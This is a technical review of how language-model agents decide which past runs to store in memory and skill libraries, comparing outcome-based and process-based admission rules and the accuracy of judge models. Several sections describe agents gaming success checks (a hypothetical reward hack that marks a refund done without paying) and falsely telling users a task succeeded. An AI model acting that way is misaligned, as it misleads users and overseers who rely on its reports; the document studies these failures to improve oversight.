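# Outcome-based criteria for admitting agent trajectories into memory and skill libraries

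## How an agent decides which past runs to keep

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out a task by choosing one action after another. The model receives an instruction and a description of the current situation, such as the text of a web page or a reply from a database, and produces an action, such as a click, a query or a line of code. The surrounding software executes the action and returns the result, and the model chooses again. The cycle ends when the model issues a stop command or reaches a step limit. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this cycle with the "one-shot" chatbot, which answers once and stops.

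A trajectory, or run, is the ordered record of what an agent observed, did and said during one attempt. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a store of such records in *Beyond Retrieval*. Each record holds the original instruction, the observations and actions in order, every call to an outside tool with its arguments and the reply, any file or other product left at the end, and the verdict of the program that checked the result.

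By default, an agent learns nothing from this record. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers set during training, and on its context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. Carrying out a task doesn't change the weights, and the context window empties when the session ends. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, give the example of a coding agent that has fixed the same type of error a hundred times and treats the next instance as new.

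An agent can keep procedures as text or code in an external store and load only what the present task calls for. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026) identifies problems with two alternatives. Putting every known procedure into the prompt uses more tokens as the set grows, whether or not the task needs those procedures. Further training can write procedures into the model's weights, but the procedures depend on tools, interfaces and company conventions that change faster than anyone retrains a model.

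A memory store can help an agent considerably or make it worse, depending a good deal on what goes into it. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) kept the weights fixed and tested several agents on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks played in text. With the model Qwen3-Coder-Next, a basic agent with no memory across tasks completed 70.4% of the held-out tasks, and an agent that could look up its own past trajectories completed 84.4%. With Llama-4-Scout, the basic agent completed 29.3%, but ExpeL, an earlier method that stores rules drawn from experience, completed only 7.2%. Jiang and colleagues cite a similar split from the benchmark SkillsBench, where curated procedures raised agents' pass rates by an average of 16.2 percentage points, while procedures the agents had written for themselves lowered them by 1.3.

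### From attempt to reuse

An agent that learns through a store works in a loop. It attempts a task, and a success check determines whether the attempt worked. The check may be a software test, a comparison of the final state with the expected one, a judge model (a language model asked to assess the run), a reaction from the user, or the agent's own report. If the run passes, the system may distil it, which means turning one or more trajectories into something shorter and more general. The system then stores the run or its distilled version, usually with a description that makes it searchable.

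When a new task arrives, the system retrieves stored entries that look relevant. Most systems use an encoder to convert the new request and the stored descriptions into vectors, then return the entries whose vectors are closest to the request's. The agent reads these entries as guidance or runs them as code, which produces a new trajectory, and the loop starts again. In *Memento-Skills* (2026), which uses a model with frozen weights, the system raises a skill's score after a successful run and rewrites the skill after a failed one.

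Agents retrieve a stored entry mainly because its task resembles the new one. Resemblance is weak evidence that the stored run was any good, so most of the quality control has to happen before storage. Li's survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) covers 124 papers, 103 of them from the first five months of 2026. It treats the line between a candidate and an admitted skill as the most important boundary in the process, because agents can easily generate plausible skills and a library improves only if something filters them. Builders appear to agree, since 17 of the 19 systems that Badhe and colleagues compare check candidate skills before storing them.

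### What the store contains

The simplest thing to keep is the raw trajectory, but it is bulky. *REM* (2026) reports that one run on a software repository produces tens of thousands of tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), most of which record abandoned paths. The store that Li and colleagues built also keeps the detours and failed attempts that came before the final success. The advantage of a raw trajectory is that it preserves what happened before anyone has interpreted it. However, Wang and colleagues point out that such a record does not guarantee that the agent's actions or explanations were correct.

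A workflow is a shorter record that describes a sequence of steps, with placeholders for the details of the original task. *Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) introduced a version for web tasks, in which "dry cat food" becomes "{product-name}". An executable skill is stored as a program, a form that *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) used for an agent playing Minecraft. More recently, *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (2026) used executable skills in a robot system. After a successful run, the system extracts self-contained Python functions from the code that the robot executed, gives them parameters, and saves each with a description, its preconditions and its expected effects.

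Li counts six structurally different things that papers call a "skill". For most purposes, it is enough to define a skill as a saved procedure, in code or written instructions, that an agent can reuse on a later task. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) defines it almost the same way and adds that it usually takes the form of a file named SKILL.md. A workflow is therefore one kind of skill, and a skill library is the store of skills that remains after a task ends.

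### The write policy

The write policy is the rule that decides whether a trajectory, or a skill made from it, enters the store. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a function that takes a task and its execution and returns 1 (store) or 0 (discard). The paper compares four such functions on three agents: one that answers questions about hospital records by writing code, one that predicts a path for a self-driving car, and one that identifies attacks in network traffic. All three agents started with a small memory. The first policy added nothing to it, the second added every run, the third added only runs that a judge model approved, and the fourth added only runs whose output agreed with the known correct answer. This check against the correct answer stood in for a careful human reviewer.

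| Write policy | Hospital records (% correct) | Driving (% success) | Network attacks (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add nothing | 16.89 | 40.53 | 60.25 |
| Add everything | 13.04 | 32.48 | 60.00 |
| Add what a judge model approves | 31.35 | 37.03 | 60.67 |
| Add what agrees with the correct answer | 38.86 | 50.94 | 63.33 |

Adding every run to memory was worse than adding none, though only barely for network attacks. Using the judge model to select runs helped greatly with hospital records, but on the driving task the agent did worse than with a fixed memory. Most of these experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so the percentages are dated. The ranking of the methods is more informative. Xiong and colleagues attribute it to a tendency they call experience-following, in which the more closely a new task resembles a retrieved one, the more closely the agent's output resembles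 the stored output. A stored error therefore matters more than a single error, because the agent repeats it on later tasks that retrieve the entry.

Even the strictest policy in that comparison used only the results of runs. Let t be a trajectory, and let U(t) be 1 if t passes the success check and 0 if it fails. Two families of write policy follow.

An outcome criterion stores t exactly when U(t) = 1.

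Under a process criterion, the agent stores a run t only if U(t) = 1 and G(t) = 1, where G is a further condition on the run's steps.

Li and colleagues used a clear outcome criterion to build their store of 623 runs from three test environments. They added a run only after the environment's own checker had accepted the run's final state.

A policy is an outcome criterion if it relies only on a check of whether the task was done. This holds even when the check is done by a judge model that reads the whole trajectory. The verdict from this check, U(t), can be wrong.

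*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026), a paper on evaluating agents, provides a worked-out model for G. It multiplies U(t) by six conditions, each worth 0 or 1, so a single failure makes the product 0. Four conditions concern integrity: the agent obeyed the rules, stated them accurately, described its own actions truthfully, and correctly reported the data its tools returned. The other two are that the agent respected the user's stated wishes and answered the user's questions. Cao and colleagues designed the product to score agents on a benchmark, but it would work equally well as a write policy.

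Given the same runs and the same success check, a process criterion by definition stores a subset of what an outcome criterion stores. It can keep out bad entries, but it can also exclude good ones if G is badly defined, and it can never recover a sound run that the success check wrongly failed. It also requires someone to write down what a proper run looks like or trust a model to judge it.

### An invented refund

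Suppose an airline uses an agent for customer service. Refund eligibility depends on the fare, and the airline's rules require the agent to check eligibility before it pays. A passenger asks for a refund. The agent takes her booking number, calls the refund tool and tells her the money is on its way, without looking up the fare. She happens to be eligible, so the database ends up in the same state a careful agent would have produced. The success check compares the final database with the expected one, finds they match and returns U(t) = 1. The system then distils the run into a workflow called "process a refund": ask for {booking-number}, call the refund tool, confirm the payment.

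A process criterion that set G(t) = 1 only when an eligibility lookup comes before the refund would have kept this run out. An outcome criterion admits it, and distillation then makes the fault harder to find. Someone who knew the rules might notice the missing lookup in the raw trajectory, but the distilled workflow has only three steps, and they look complete. When a later passenger asks for a refund on a ticket that does not allow one, the agent has a stored workflow that issues the refund without checking eligibility.

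The success check catches some of this carelessness. If the first passenger had been ineligible, the refund would have left the database in the wrong state, U(t) would have been 0, and the system would have discarded the run. But the system still keeps careless runs that end well. If nine in ten of the passengers who ask are eligible, then for every ten careless refunds the system will on average store nine successes, all in agreement, and discard the one run that exposed the problem.

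### Four kinds of bad entry

An outcome criterion does not distinguish the refund run from a good one, because both have U(t) = 1 and the policy uses only that value. The same is true of three other kinds of bad entry, each of which can occur at the airline desk.

A false admission is a trajectory that the system stores as a success even though the agent failed the task. For example, a refund tool returns an error, but the agent tells a passenger that the payment went through, and a judge model that reads the closing messages scores the run as a success. The judge's verdict is wrong, and a more accurate check would prevent the error.

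A corrupt success reaches the required end state while breaking a rule or misinforming the user. The refund run is one example, because the agent skipped a required eligibility check. Another would be a run in which the agent checked everything and paid the right amount, but told the passenger the wrong date for the money's arrival. Even an error-free comparison of databases would pass both runs.

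A shortcut, or reward hack, passes the check without doing what the task was meant to achieve. If the check reads only the booking's status field, an agent can set that field to "refunded" and send no money. Any run stored because of a shortcut is also a false admission. It deserves its own name because the entry preserves a method for passing the check that will work again wherever the same check applies.

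A lucky success is a run in which the agent's action carried a real chance of harm, but no harm occurred. The refund run is also a lucky success, because the agent paid without knowing whether it should. A run can be lucky without breaking a rule. Suppose two passengers share a surname, the airline's manual doesn't cover the situation, and the agent correctly guesses which booking is meant. A process criterion based on the manual would admit that run. Cao and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own conditions, which do not cover breaches of unwritten professional norms.

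## What Voyager, workflow memory and later skill libraries count as success

In 2023 Wang and colleagues built Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft by writing short programs and keeping the ones that work. Later systems work with websites, office software and simulated households, but most still do as Voyager did: they attempt a task, check the result and store what passed. They differ mainly in who or what checks the result and what information the checker has.

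### How Voyager adds a skill

In Minecraft, a player gathers materials and turns them into tools that can gather better materials. Voyager's main model, GPT-4, proposes each task based on the player's inventory, surroundings and past record, with the general aim of discovering as many different things as possible.

1. It retrieves the five most relevant skills from the library. The search query combines feedback from the game with a suggestion from a cheaper model, GPT-3.5, about how to do the task.
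2. GPT-4 writes a function in JavaScript, with the retrieved skills and a set of basic game commands in its prompt.
3. The game runs the function and returns the player's new state, any progress messages and any errors.
4. A second instance of GPT-4, the critic, decides whether the player has completed the task. If not, it explains what to do differently.
5. After a failure, GPT-4 rewrites the function with the help of the critique and the errors. It gets four rounds in all, after which the system records the task as failed and asks for another.
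6. After a success, the system stores the function. GPT-3.5 writes a description of it, and an encoder turns the description into the vector that later searches will match.

Voyager uses a simple outcome criterion. Its published pseudocode adds a function to the library if the critic returns "true", with no other requirement. Wang and colleagues used a model as the critic so that they would not have to program a separate check for every task GPT-4 might propose.

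### What the critic is shown

The critic's full prompt, printed in the paper's appendix, contains the task, some general advice about it, and a description of the game after the function has run: the player's location, the time, nearby blocks, health, hunger, equipment, inventory and the contents of any chests. The critic does not receive the function, the errors, the progress messages or the state of the game before the function ran.

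The critic therefore cannot directly distinguish what the function achieved from what was already true. The worked examples in the prompt make this worse. They accept rotten flesh in the inventory as proof that the player killed a zombie, a full hunger bar as proof that the player ate, and nearby farmland and wheat as proof that the player planted a seed. A player who was carrying rotten flesh from an earlier fight, or who happened to stand beside an existing wheat field, would pass. These would be false admissions, even though the critic had followed its instructions correctly. The one critic error that Wang and colleagues describe was a false rejection, in which the critic did not accept spider string as evidence that the player had beaten a spider.

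Voyager reduces the problem by restricting the tasks. Its task-proposal prompt tells GPT-4 to avoid tasks that the player's status cannot confirm, which rules out building, placing and trading. The success check therefore limits which skills the agent tries to learn, as well as which ones enter the library.

The prompt for writing code also includes rules about method. One limits a function's search for blocks to a distance of 32 and adds "Do not cheat." The critic cannot enforce this rule because it never reads the code, so a function that searched farther and obtained the right items could still pass. The same prompt states that the completeness check depends on the final inventory.

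craftWoodenPlanks, one of the stored skills printed in the appendix, has a different fault. It looks for a log in the player's inventory and mines one if there is none. It then chooses the plank type from the result of the first search. If that search found nothing, the function has no plank name to pass to the crafting command, even though the player now holds a log. The function therefore works only if the player starts with a log. A test that starts this way never reaches the faulty lines and ends with the planks that the critic checks for.

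### What Voyager's results measure

Wang and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time and counted how many distinct items the player discovered. Without the critic, the count fell by 73%, the largest drop for any of the three kinds of feedback. This result does not isolate the effect on the library, although it is often the first number cited in favour of checking results. Besides controlling which skills enter the library, the critic decides when to stop working on a task and writes the advice for the next attempt, so removing it takes away all three functions.

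A test in a new world gives more direct evidence for the library itself. Starting with an empty inventory, Voyager completed four unfamiliar tasks in an average of 18 to 21 rounds of prompting each, while a version without the library needed 26 to 36. The library also helped AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent of the time, which completed none of the four tasks alone but completed three of them at least once in three tries when given Voyager's skills.

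All of these figures measure progress in what the paper calls a "safe and harmless" game. If the player dies, the software revives it nearby with its belongings intact. A function that endangers the player but reaches the diamonds half the time can just be run again, and a count of items doesn't record the danger. Wang and colleagues note that physical robots would need safety constraints imposed by people.

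### Agent Workflow Memory

A different team, also Wang and colleagues, applied the idea to websites in 2024 with Agent Workflow Memory. Its online version needs no examples from people. The agent attempts a series of tasks on a website. After each attempt, a judge model reads the instruction and the trajectory and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. A model turns the run into one or more workflows only if the judge returns 1, and the system adds these to the agent's prompt for the next task.

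The judge comes from *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which reports that its judge models agreed with benchmarks' own scoring between 74.4% and 92.9% of the time. The judge outputs a single digit, and the memory system receives no other information about the quality of a run.

The instructions for writing workflows call for routines that recur across tasks, have at least two steps each, and use placeholders for details specific to one run. Each step contains a description of the page, the agent's reasoning and the action. Workflows can build on one another. On a map website, the agent first learned to find a place by its name, then used those steps to begin a longer workflow for finding a place's zip code. Some details of the original run can remain despite the placeholders. A workflow from a software-development site replaces the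 project's name with "{RepositoryName}" but still includes a click on element 311, a number that identifies one link on one page.

The main test was WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on working copies of shopping, forum, mapping, software-development and content-management sites. Agent Workflow Memory completed 35.5% of the tasks, compared with 23.5% for BrowserGym, the best published agent at the time that did not rely on people's knowledge of the sites. Both used GPT-4, and the percentages are now dated. BrowserGym normally received two representations of each page. With only the one that Agent Workflow Memory used, it completed 15.0%, so the gap is larger on equal terms.

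WebArena's designers generated many tasks from shared templates, so a workflow from one task might solve only its near-copies. Wang and colleagues checked this by keeping one task per template. Agent Workflow Memory still completed 33.2% of these tasks, against 20.5% for BrowserGym with the same page representation. The gain also did not depend on a model's skill at rewriting runs, since a rule-based method that removed duplicate runs and invalid actions did just as well on the full benchmark, completing 35.6% of tasks.

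According to the paper, the judge sometimes approves failed runs, and these produce incorrect workflows. A second benchmark, Mind2Web, gives some idea of the effect because it includes human-annotated examples. On tasks similar to those examples, workflows from the annotated runs led to 45.1% correct steps, and workflows from the agent's own approved runs led to 43.6%. But on unfamiliar kinds of website, experience of the right sites mattered more than reliable labels, and the agent's own runs led to 35.5% correct steps, compared with 32.6% for the annotated runs.

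### Testing the skill before storing it

A judge's approval of a run doesn't cover the workflow that a model later writes from it, which may contain new mistakes. Wang, Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks*, addressed this by writing skills as programs and running them before storage. Their method, Agent Skill Induction, starts like Agent Workflow Memory, with an attempt that a judge model evaluates. If the judge approves the run, a model turns it into one or more Python functions and rewrites the original sequence of actions to call them.

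The test repeats the original task. Suppose the user asked how many reviews mention the word "satisfied", and the answer is 2. The rewritten run opens the review page with one new function, searches for the word with another, and sends the user the message "2". Running this whole sequence would give the user the right answer even if both functions were broken, because the message already contains it. The system therefore cuts every basic action after the last call to a new function and runs the rest. The agent then has to finish the task, in this example by reading the number off the page.

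A new function enters the library if the test run meets three conditions:

- The judge model decides that the run completed the task.
- The run calls at least one of the new functions.
- Every call to a new function changes something in the environment.

The second and third are conditions on the steps, so in the terms set out earlier this is a process criterion. But it is a very thin one. The conditions establish that the function ran and did something, and they have nothing to do with whether the agent followed any rules. In the invented airline case, "process a refund" would pass the test easily. The test repeats the original request, so the passenger is the same eligible passenger, and the missing eligibility check makes no difference to the result. (Repeating the request on a live system would also pay her twice, so a test of this kind needs a sandbox.)

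The judge's prompt comes closer to examining conduct in one respect. It includes the user's request, the list of actions, the final page and the agent's reply, along with a warning to look for missing steps. For example, if the user wants the most-searched products and the agent never sorted the list, the task has probably failed. The judge uses the steps in this case as evidence about the result. For tasks that change something on a site, however, the judge need not consider the agent's reply under the prompt, so an agent could pass after updating an address correctly but telling the user something false about it.

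With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the model for all three, Agent Skill Induction completed 40.4% of WebArena tasks, Agent Workflow Memory completed 36.3%, and an agent with no stored skills completed 32.7%. Agent Skill Induction's test rejected many new programs. On the shopping site, new programs passed in 15.6% of the turns, whereas Agent Workflow Memory added new workflows in 31.4%.

Wang and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of testing from the effect of using programs:

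| What the agent had on the shopping site | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|
| Untested workflows, as text in the prompt | 32.6 |
| Tested skills, as programs in the prompt | 36.4 |
| Tested skills, rewritten as text in the prompt | 39.0 |
| Tested skills, as functions the agent can call | 40.1 |

The agent without any skills also completed 32.6% of tasks on this site, so the untested workflows added nothing in this comparison. The rise from 32.6% to 39.0% with tested skills is the best evidence among these systems that a stricter check produces a better library. But testing may not account for the whole rise, because the tested skills were first written as programs, and a model may write programs more carefully than workflows. The comparison did not include untested programs.

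### Training a model to write better skills

Voyager and the two web systems do not change the model's weights. Several later systems use reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights as it attempts many tasks, to make rewarded behaviour more likely. In these systems, the success check is also used to train the model to write and choose skills.

*Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) presents SAGE, a method in which an agent operates AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, by writing functions and calling them immediately. The agent saves a function if it runs without error. This is a weaker condition than task success, since a function can run without error and still do the wrong thing. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) makes a related criticism of SkillWeaver, a system for web agents whose tests may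 show only that a function does not crash immediately.

SAGE includes task success in its reward. During training, the agent does two similar tasks in a row and can use functions from the first in the second. Let r₁ and r₂ be the scores for the two tasks, each between 0 and 1, where 1 means full success.

The first task earns r₁, plus 1 if both tasks succeed and the second uses a function from the first.

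The second task earns r₂, plus 1 if it succeeds and uses a function from the first.

A function that contributes to two successes therefore doubles the reward for each. Unlike a simple reward for success, this encourages the model to write code that is useful beyond the current task. When Wang and colleagues trained with the simple reward instead, the agent completed all three related tasks in 55.4% of scenarios, compared with 60.7% under the full method. The bonus depends only on results, so a shortcut that passed both checks would also earn it.

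The trained agent completed 72.0% of individual tasks with its library and 71.4% with the library empty, a difference well within the variation between runs. The library had more effect on consistency and speed, raising the share of fully completed scenarios from 54.8% to 60.7% and cutting the average task from 16.0 steps to 12.1. These results depend on the agent knowing which past tasks belong to the same scenario. When it had to find skills by comparing vectors, as most deployed systems do, the share of fully completed scenarios fell to 56.0%.

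*Skill1* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the outcome criterion more strictly. The agent attempts a household task in ALFWorld or a purchase on a simulated shopping site, and the environment returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. After every attempt, the agent writes a strategy and a description of when to use it, but the strategy enters the library only if the attempt scored 1.

The same digit trains the model to choose skills, use them and write new ones. For writing, the reward is the result of the current attempt minus the highest running success average among the skills that the search returned. If a new strategy succeeds, the reward is 0.8 when the best existing skill averages 0.2, but only 0.1 when it averages 0.9, because the library already handles that kind of task well. The model therefore learns to write skills where the library is weak, without a separate measure of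 skill quality.

Skill1, which learns from one binary signal per attempt, completed 97.5% of the ALFWorld tasks using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that completes 14.8% without training or help. The best comparison method trained without a skill library reached 90.8%. Skill1's result is probably the strongest single piece of evidence for outcome criteria.

### Using failed runs as well

An outcome criterion discards failed trajectories, which may hold information that successful ones lack. Some recent systems keep the failures and use the success check to separate them from the successes.

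*SKILLRL* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives both successful and failed runs to a stronger model, OpenAI's o3. The model extracts the decisions that led to each success. For each failure, it identifies where the run went wrong, what reasoning was faulty, what the agent should have done and how to avoid similar failures. During training, the system looks for types of task on which the agent still does badly, asks o3 for new skills for them, and adds those skills to the library without testing them first. The advice in these skills about what would have worked is o3's hypothesis, since no run has followed it.

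The hypotheses seem useful on the whole. SkillRL reached 89.9% on ALFWorld, and 84.4% without the skills added during training. The same training method without any skills reached 77.6%. Xia and colleagues go too far in crediting the skills with the whole 12.3-point difference, because their agent first learned from demonstrations written by o3 and the comparison agent did not. Without the demonstrations, SkillRL fell to 65.2%.

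*Trace2Skill* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) checks lessons from failure more carefully. It first collects many runs and labels each by whether its answer was correct. One model reads each success once and proposes additions to a skill document. Another investigates each failure and may open the files involved, compare the output with the correct answer and test a fix. If it cannot establish why the run failed, the system discards its proposal. A final stage merges the remaining proposals into one document, favouring points that recur across runs. This preference gives some protection against a single misleading run, but it doesn't guard against a fault that most successful runs share.

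In tests with spreadsheets, neither successes nor failures were reliably the better source of lessons. When a large Qwen model improved a human-written skill, lessons from failures raised its score by 17.5 points, lessons from successes by 18.0, and both together by 21.5. On questions about Wikipedia tables, which the system had not practised, the skill built from successes alone lowered the same model's score by 10.35 points, while the one built from failures raised it by 1.62. But when the model started from its own weak draft, successes gave a much larger gain than failures on these questions.

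*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang et al., 2025) also learns from failures, but it keeps lessons separate and retrieves the relevant ones for each task. Ni et al. report that their single merged document did better than a memory of this type. *SkillForge* (2026) likewise writes skills from summaries of both successful and failed runs.

### The checks compared

| System | What decides success | Evidence it uses | What the system stores | Condition on the process |
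|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | GPT-4 critic | The task and the player's final state | A function | None |
| Agent Workflow Memory (online) | Judge model | The instruction and the trajectory | Workflows in the agent's prompt | None |
| Agent Skill Induction | Judge model, for the original run and again for a test run | The request, actions, final page and reply | Functions the agent can call | The test run must call a new function, and each call must have an effect |
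| SAGE | The benchmark's own check, for training only | The result of the task | Functions the agent can call | The function must run without error |
| Skill1 | The simulated environment | The result of the task | A written strategy and when to use it | None |
| SkillRL | The simulated environment, to sort runs | The result of the task | Written principles from successes and failures | None |
| Trace2Skill | The benchmark's own check, to sort runs | The final answer | One skill document with supporting files | None for successes; for failures, an established cause |

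The entries in the last column concern whether code works or a diagnosis is right. None of the seven systems checks whether the agent had permission to do what it did, skipped a required step, or told the user the truth. *Work2Skill* (2026), which writes skills from recordings of people using software, also has no success check. It verifies the skill's format and the use of certain tools, but does not run the skill before using it.

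### The case for outcome criteria

Researchers have good reasons to keep choosing outcome criteria, one of which is that they take little extra work to apply. Skill1 needs no extra step to judge a run, because it uses the reward that the environment already returns for training. Agent Workflow Memory needs one extra model call per run. Agent Skill Induction, the most demanding of the web systems, needs only a repeat of the task for each approved run.

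Another advantage of outcome criteria is that nobody has to write down how a task should be done. This may matter little for an airline with a manual, but Voyager invents its own tasks, and Agent Workflow Memory starts on a website with no examples of how to use it. If people wrote a rule with one method in mind, it might exclude a better one that the agent had found. An outcome criterion accepts any method that works, which is valuable when the aim is discovery.

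The libraries also raise success rates across several kinds of task and several generations of model. Most of this evidence compares agents with and without a library, so it supports the library as a whole more than the outcome check in particular. Xiong and colleagues' test of write policies, described earlier, and the shopping-site comparison from Agent Skill Induction bear directly on the check. Both indicate that an outcome check is far better than no check, and that making it more accurate improves results.

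Success rates on WebArena, ALFWorld and AppWorld measure whether the task got done. If a library taught an agent to skip a required confirmation and the agent finished more tasks as a result, its success rate would go up. The reported gains are real gains in completing tasks, but they don't show whether agents broke rules in ways that left the final result intact.

### Mixed results for skills that agents write themselves

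Self-written skills do not always help, even with task completion. In the SkillsBench averages mentioned earlier, curated skills helped and self-written ones hurt slightly, which seems hard to reconcile with the results from Skill1 or Agent Skill Induction. The systems above suggest two explanations.

Self-written skills appear to help much more when they draw on records of the model's own runs than when they draw only on its general knowledge. Ni and colleagues asked their large model to write a spreadsheet skill without any runs to learn from. With this skill it passed 26.17% of the verified spreadsheet tasks, slightly fewer than the 27.67% it passed with no skill at all. After the system revised the skill using the model's own runs, the score rose to between 40% and 49%, depending on which runs it used. Both kinds of skill are called "self-written", but an average over skills written from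 general knowledge is weak evidence about skills revised from runs.

The other explanation is that an agent may be bad at using what it has stored. Before any training, SAGE's agent completed 30.7% of individual tasks with its library and 34.7% with the library empty, although each figure is uncertain by about three points. Wang and colleagues suspect that the untrained model applied skills where they did not fit. But on the stricter measure of completing all three related tasks, the library raised the untrained agent's score from 14.9% to 19.6%.

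Even a well-written skill can help one model and hurt another. Ni and colleagues also tested a spreadsheet skill written by people at Anthropic. It raised the larger Qwen model's score on the verified tasks from 27.67% to 48.33%, but lowered the score of a smaller model in the same family from 19.00% to 9.67%. A run by the larger model could pass every check in the table above and still yield a skill that makes the smaller model perform worse.

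## How often the success check is wrong

Every write policy that checks results can accept a failed run, which produces a false admission, or reject a successful one. The share of successful runs that the check accepts is a, and the share of failed runs that it accepts is b. A perfect check has a = 1 and b = 0.

Papers often report overall accuracy instead, and *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) warns that this can hide a high b. If an agent completes nine tasks in ten, a check that accepts every run is 90% accurate but catches no failures.

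### What each kind of check can observe

The verdict can come from five sources. How each one errs depends largely on what it can observe.

| Source | What it can observe | How it accepts a failure | How it rejects a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmatic test | Whatever its code reads, such as a file or a program's output | The code covers only part of the task | The code expects one form of a correct answer |
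| End-state comparison | The final contents of a database or set of files | Part of the result lies outside the compared data | A valid result differs from the expected one |
| Judge model | The text and images in its prompt | A failed run reads like a successful one | The prompt leaves out the decisive evidence |
| User feedback | The agent's reply and anything the user looks up | The user trusts the reply | The user objects to something other than the result |
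| Agent's own report | The agent's actions and the replies it received | The agent assumes that an action worked | The agent overlooks its own success |

Programs can check results most directly because they can read an application's exact state, whereas a judge model may see only the last few lines in a terminal window. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared both kinds of check with human verdicts on 120 runs. Hand-built programs agreed with the humans on 113 runs, and a judge model using the same checklist agreed on 95.

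However, someone has to write a correct program for each task. In *VeriCUA*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested model-written programs in three computer environments. These programs accepted 17% to 26% of failed runs, about as many as a judge model did. On scientific software, some checked the wrong place for the result. Programs can also fail runs that should pass. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) separates cases where the checker rejects a correct result from cases where the task itself is broken, for example because its reference data is outdated.

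An end-state comparison requires knowing the right answer in advance. Benchmarks include that answer, but a company handling new requests usually doesn't have it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* adds that benchmark checkers read data that a deployed system may not have permission to access.

The agent's own report takes no extra work to obtain and is the least reliable of the five. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 customer-service runs by eight model families. In 45% of the failed airline runs and 47% of the failed retail runs, the agent told the customer that it had done the job. Some agents in a second benchmark, AppWorld, reported success every time they finished, whatever the result.

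There is little direct evidence on how often user feedback is wrong. The closest is in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), where paid annotators reviewed recorded web runs. After seeing an automatic verifier's reasoning, they changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure, because they had missed something. An ordinary user sees less than these annotators did. For example, a passenger who reads that her refund is on its way can't see that the database has no record of it.

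Users may judge success more accurately when they can test the result. In Advani's telecom tasks, a simulated customer could independently check the state of the service, and agents falsely reported success in only 3% of failed runs. Advani cautions that establishing the cause would require more environments of this kind.

### Judge models on web tasks

Most of the web systems described earlier rely on judge models, but until 2025 nobody had compared many of these judges with experts on the same runs. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,302 trajectories from agents built on four models. The 351 tasks come from five benchmarks and range from online shopping to office software. Six experts reviewed the screenshots, actions and reasoning, and recorded whether each run had succeeded. When two experts labelled the same run, they agreed 89.3% of the time, so even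 a very good judge could not be expected to match every label.

Lù and colleagues mainly measured precision, the share of accepted runs that actually succeeded. For a skill library, this is the share of stored skills that come from successful runs. None of the 12 judges reached 70% precision. The best, which used GPT-4o, reached 69.8% and accepted 83.1% of the real successes. The judging method in Agent Workflow Memory reached just under 68%, even with a newer model than its designers had used, so about a third of the runs it accepted were failures.

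The benchmarks' own rule-based checks had a precision of 83.8%, but they accepted only 55.9% of real successes. One of these rules required the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence that named the park.

Several of the judges' mistakes came from accepting the agent's claims. In one run, the user asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent only added the right cereal to the cart, but the judge reported that the agent had bought it. In another, the agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then claimed it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim as fact.

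### Where judges stand in late 2026

*To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, November 2026) tested newer judges on 292 of the AgentRewardBench runs, of which 32% were successes. The table gives a and the precision for five of these judges. The values of b follow from a, the precision and the 32% success rate.

| Judge | Successes accepted (a) | Failures accepted (b) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kev-4B | 88% | 22% | 65% |
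| GPT-5.6 without reasoning | 63% | 9% | 77% |
| GPT-5.6 with reasoning | 65% | 7% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 3% | 89% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 35% | 2% | 89% |

The GPT and Claude judges score well above 70%, a level no judge reached in 2025. Part of the gain comes from strictness, since they also reject many more real successes than the earlier judges did. The newer judges received no screenshots and only shortened versions of the agent's reasoning and the final page, which may have made them cautious.

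Kev-4B, a small model that returns probabilities instead of text, had the highest F1 score, which combines precision and recall. It would also admit more failed trajectories to a library than any other judge in the table, so F1 is a poor guide to choosing an admission filter.

The experts' labels are open to dispute too. Using their own guidelines, Rosset and colleagues re-examined 30 AgentRewardBench runs that the experts had labelled as successes and counted 8 as failures.

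*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 judges on 1,019 runs from websites, phones and desktop computers and found that they were too lenient. The judges read the agent's reasoning, its actions and the last five screenshots. The most accurate, Claude Opus 4.8, accepted 91.1% of successes and 11.1% of failures. GPT-4o accepted 31.0% of failures, and the small open model Qwen3-VL-30B accepted 53.7%. Across all the judges, wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections three to one. Subramanian's judges, by contrast, were strict, which suggests that a and b depend heavily on the tasks, the prompt and the evidence supplied, so a figure from one setting may not hold in another.

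The OSReward judges did much worse on a subset of 284 difficult runs, most of which human annotators had disagreed about. Opus 4.8 accepted 69.8% of the successes and 30.3% of the failures, and Qwen3-VL-30B accepted 98.5% of the failures. The judges relied heavily on the agent's own account. Removing the text of the agent's reasoning and actions changed 22.7% of verdicts, while changing which screenshots the judge received changed only 5% to 7%.

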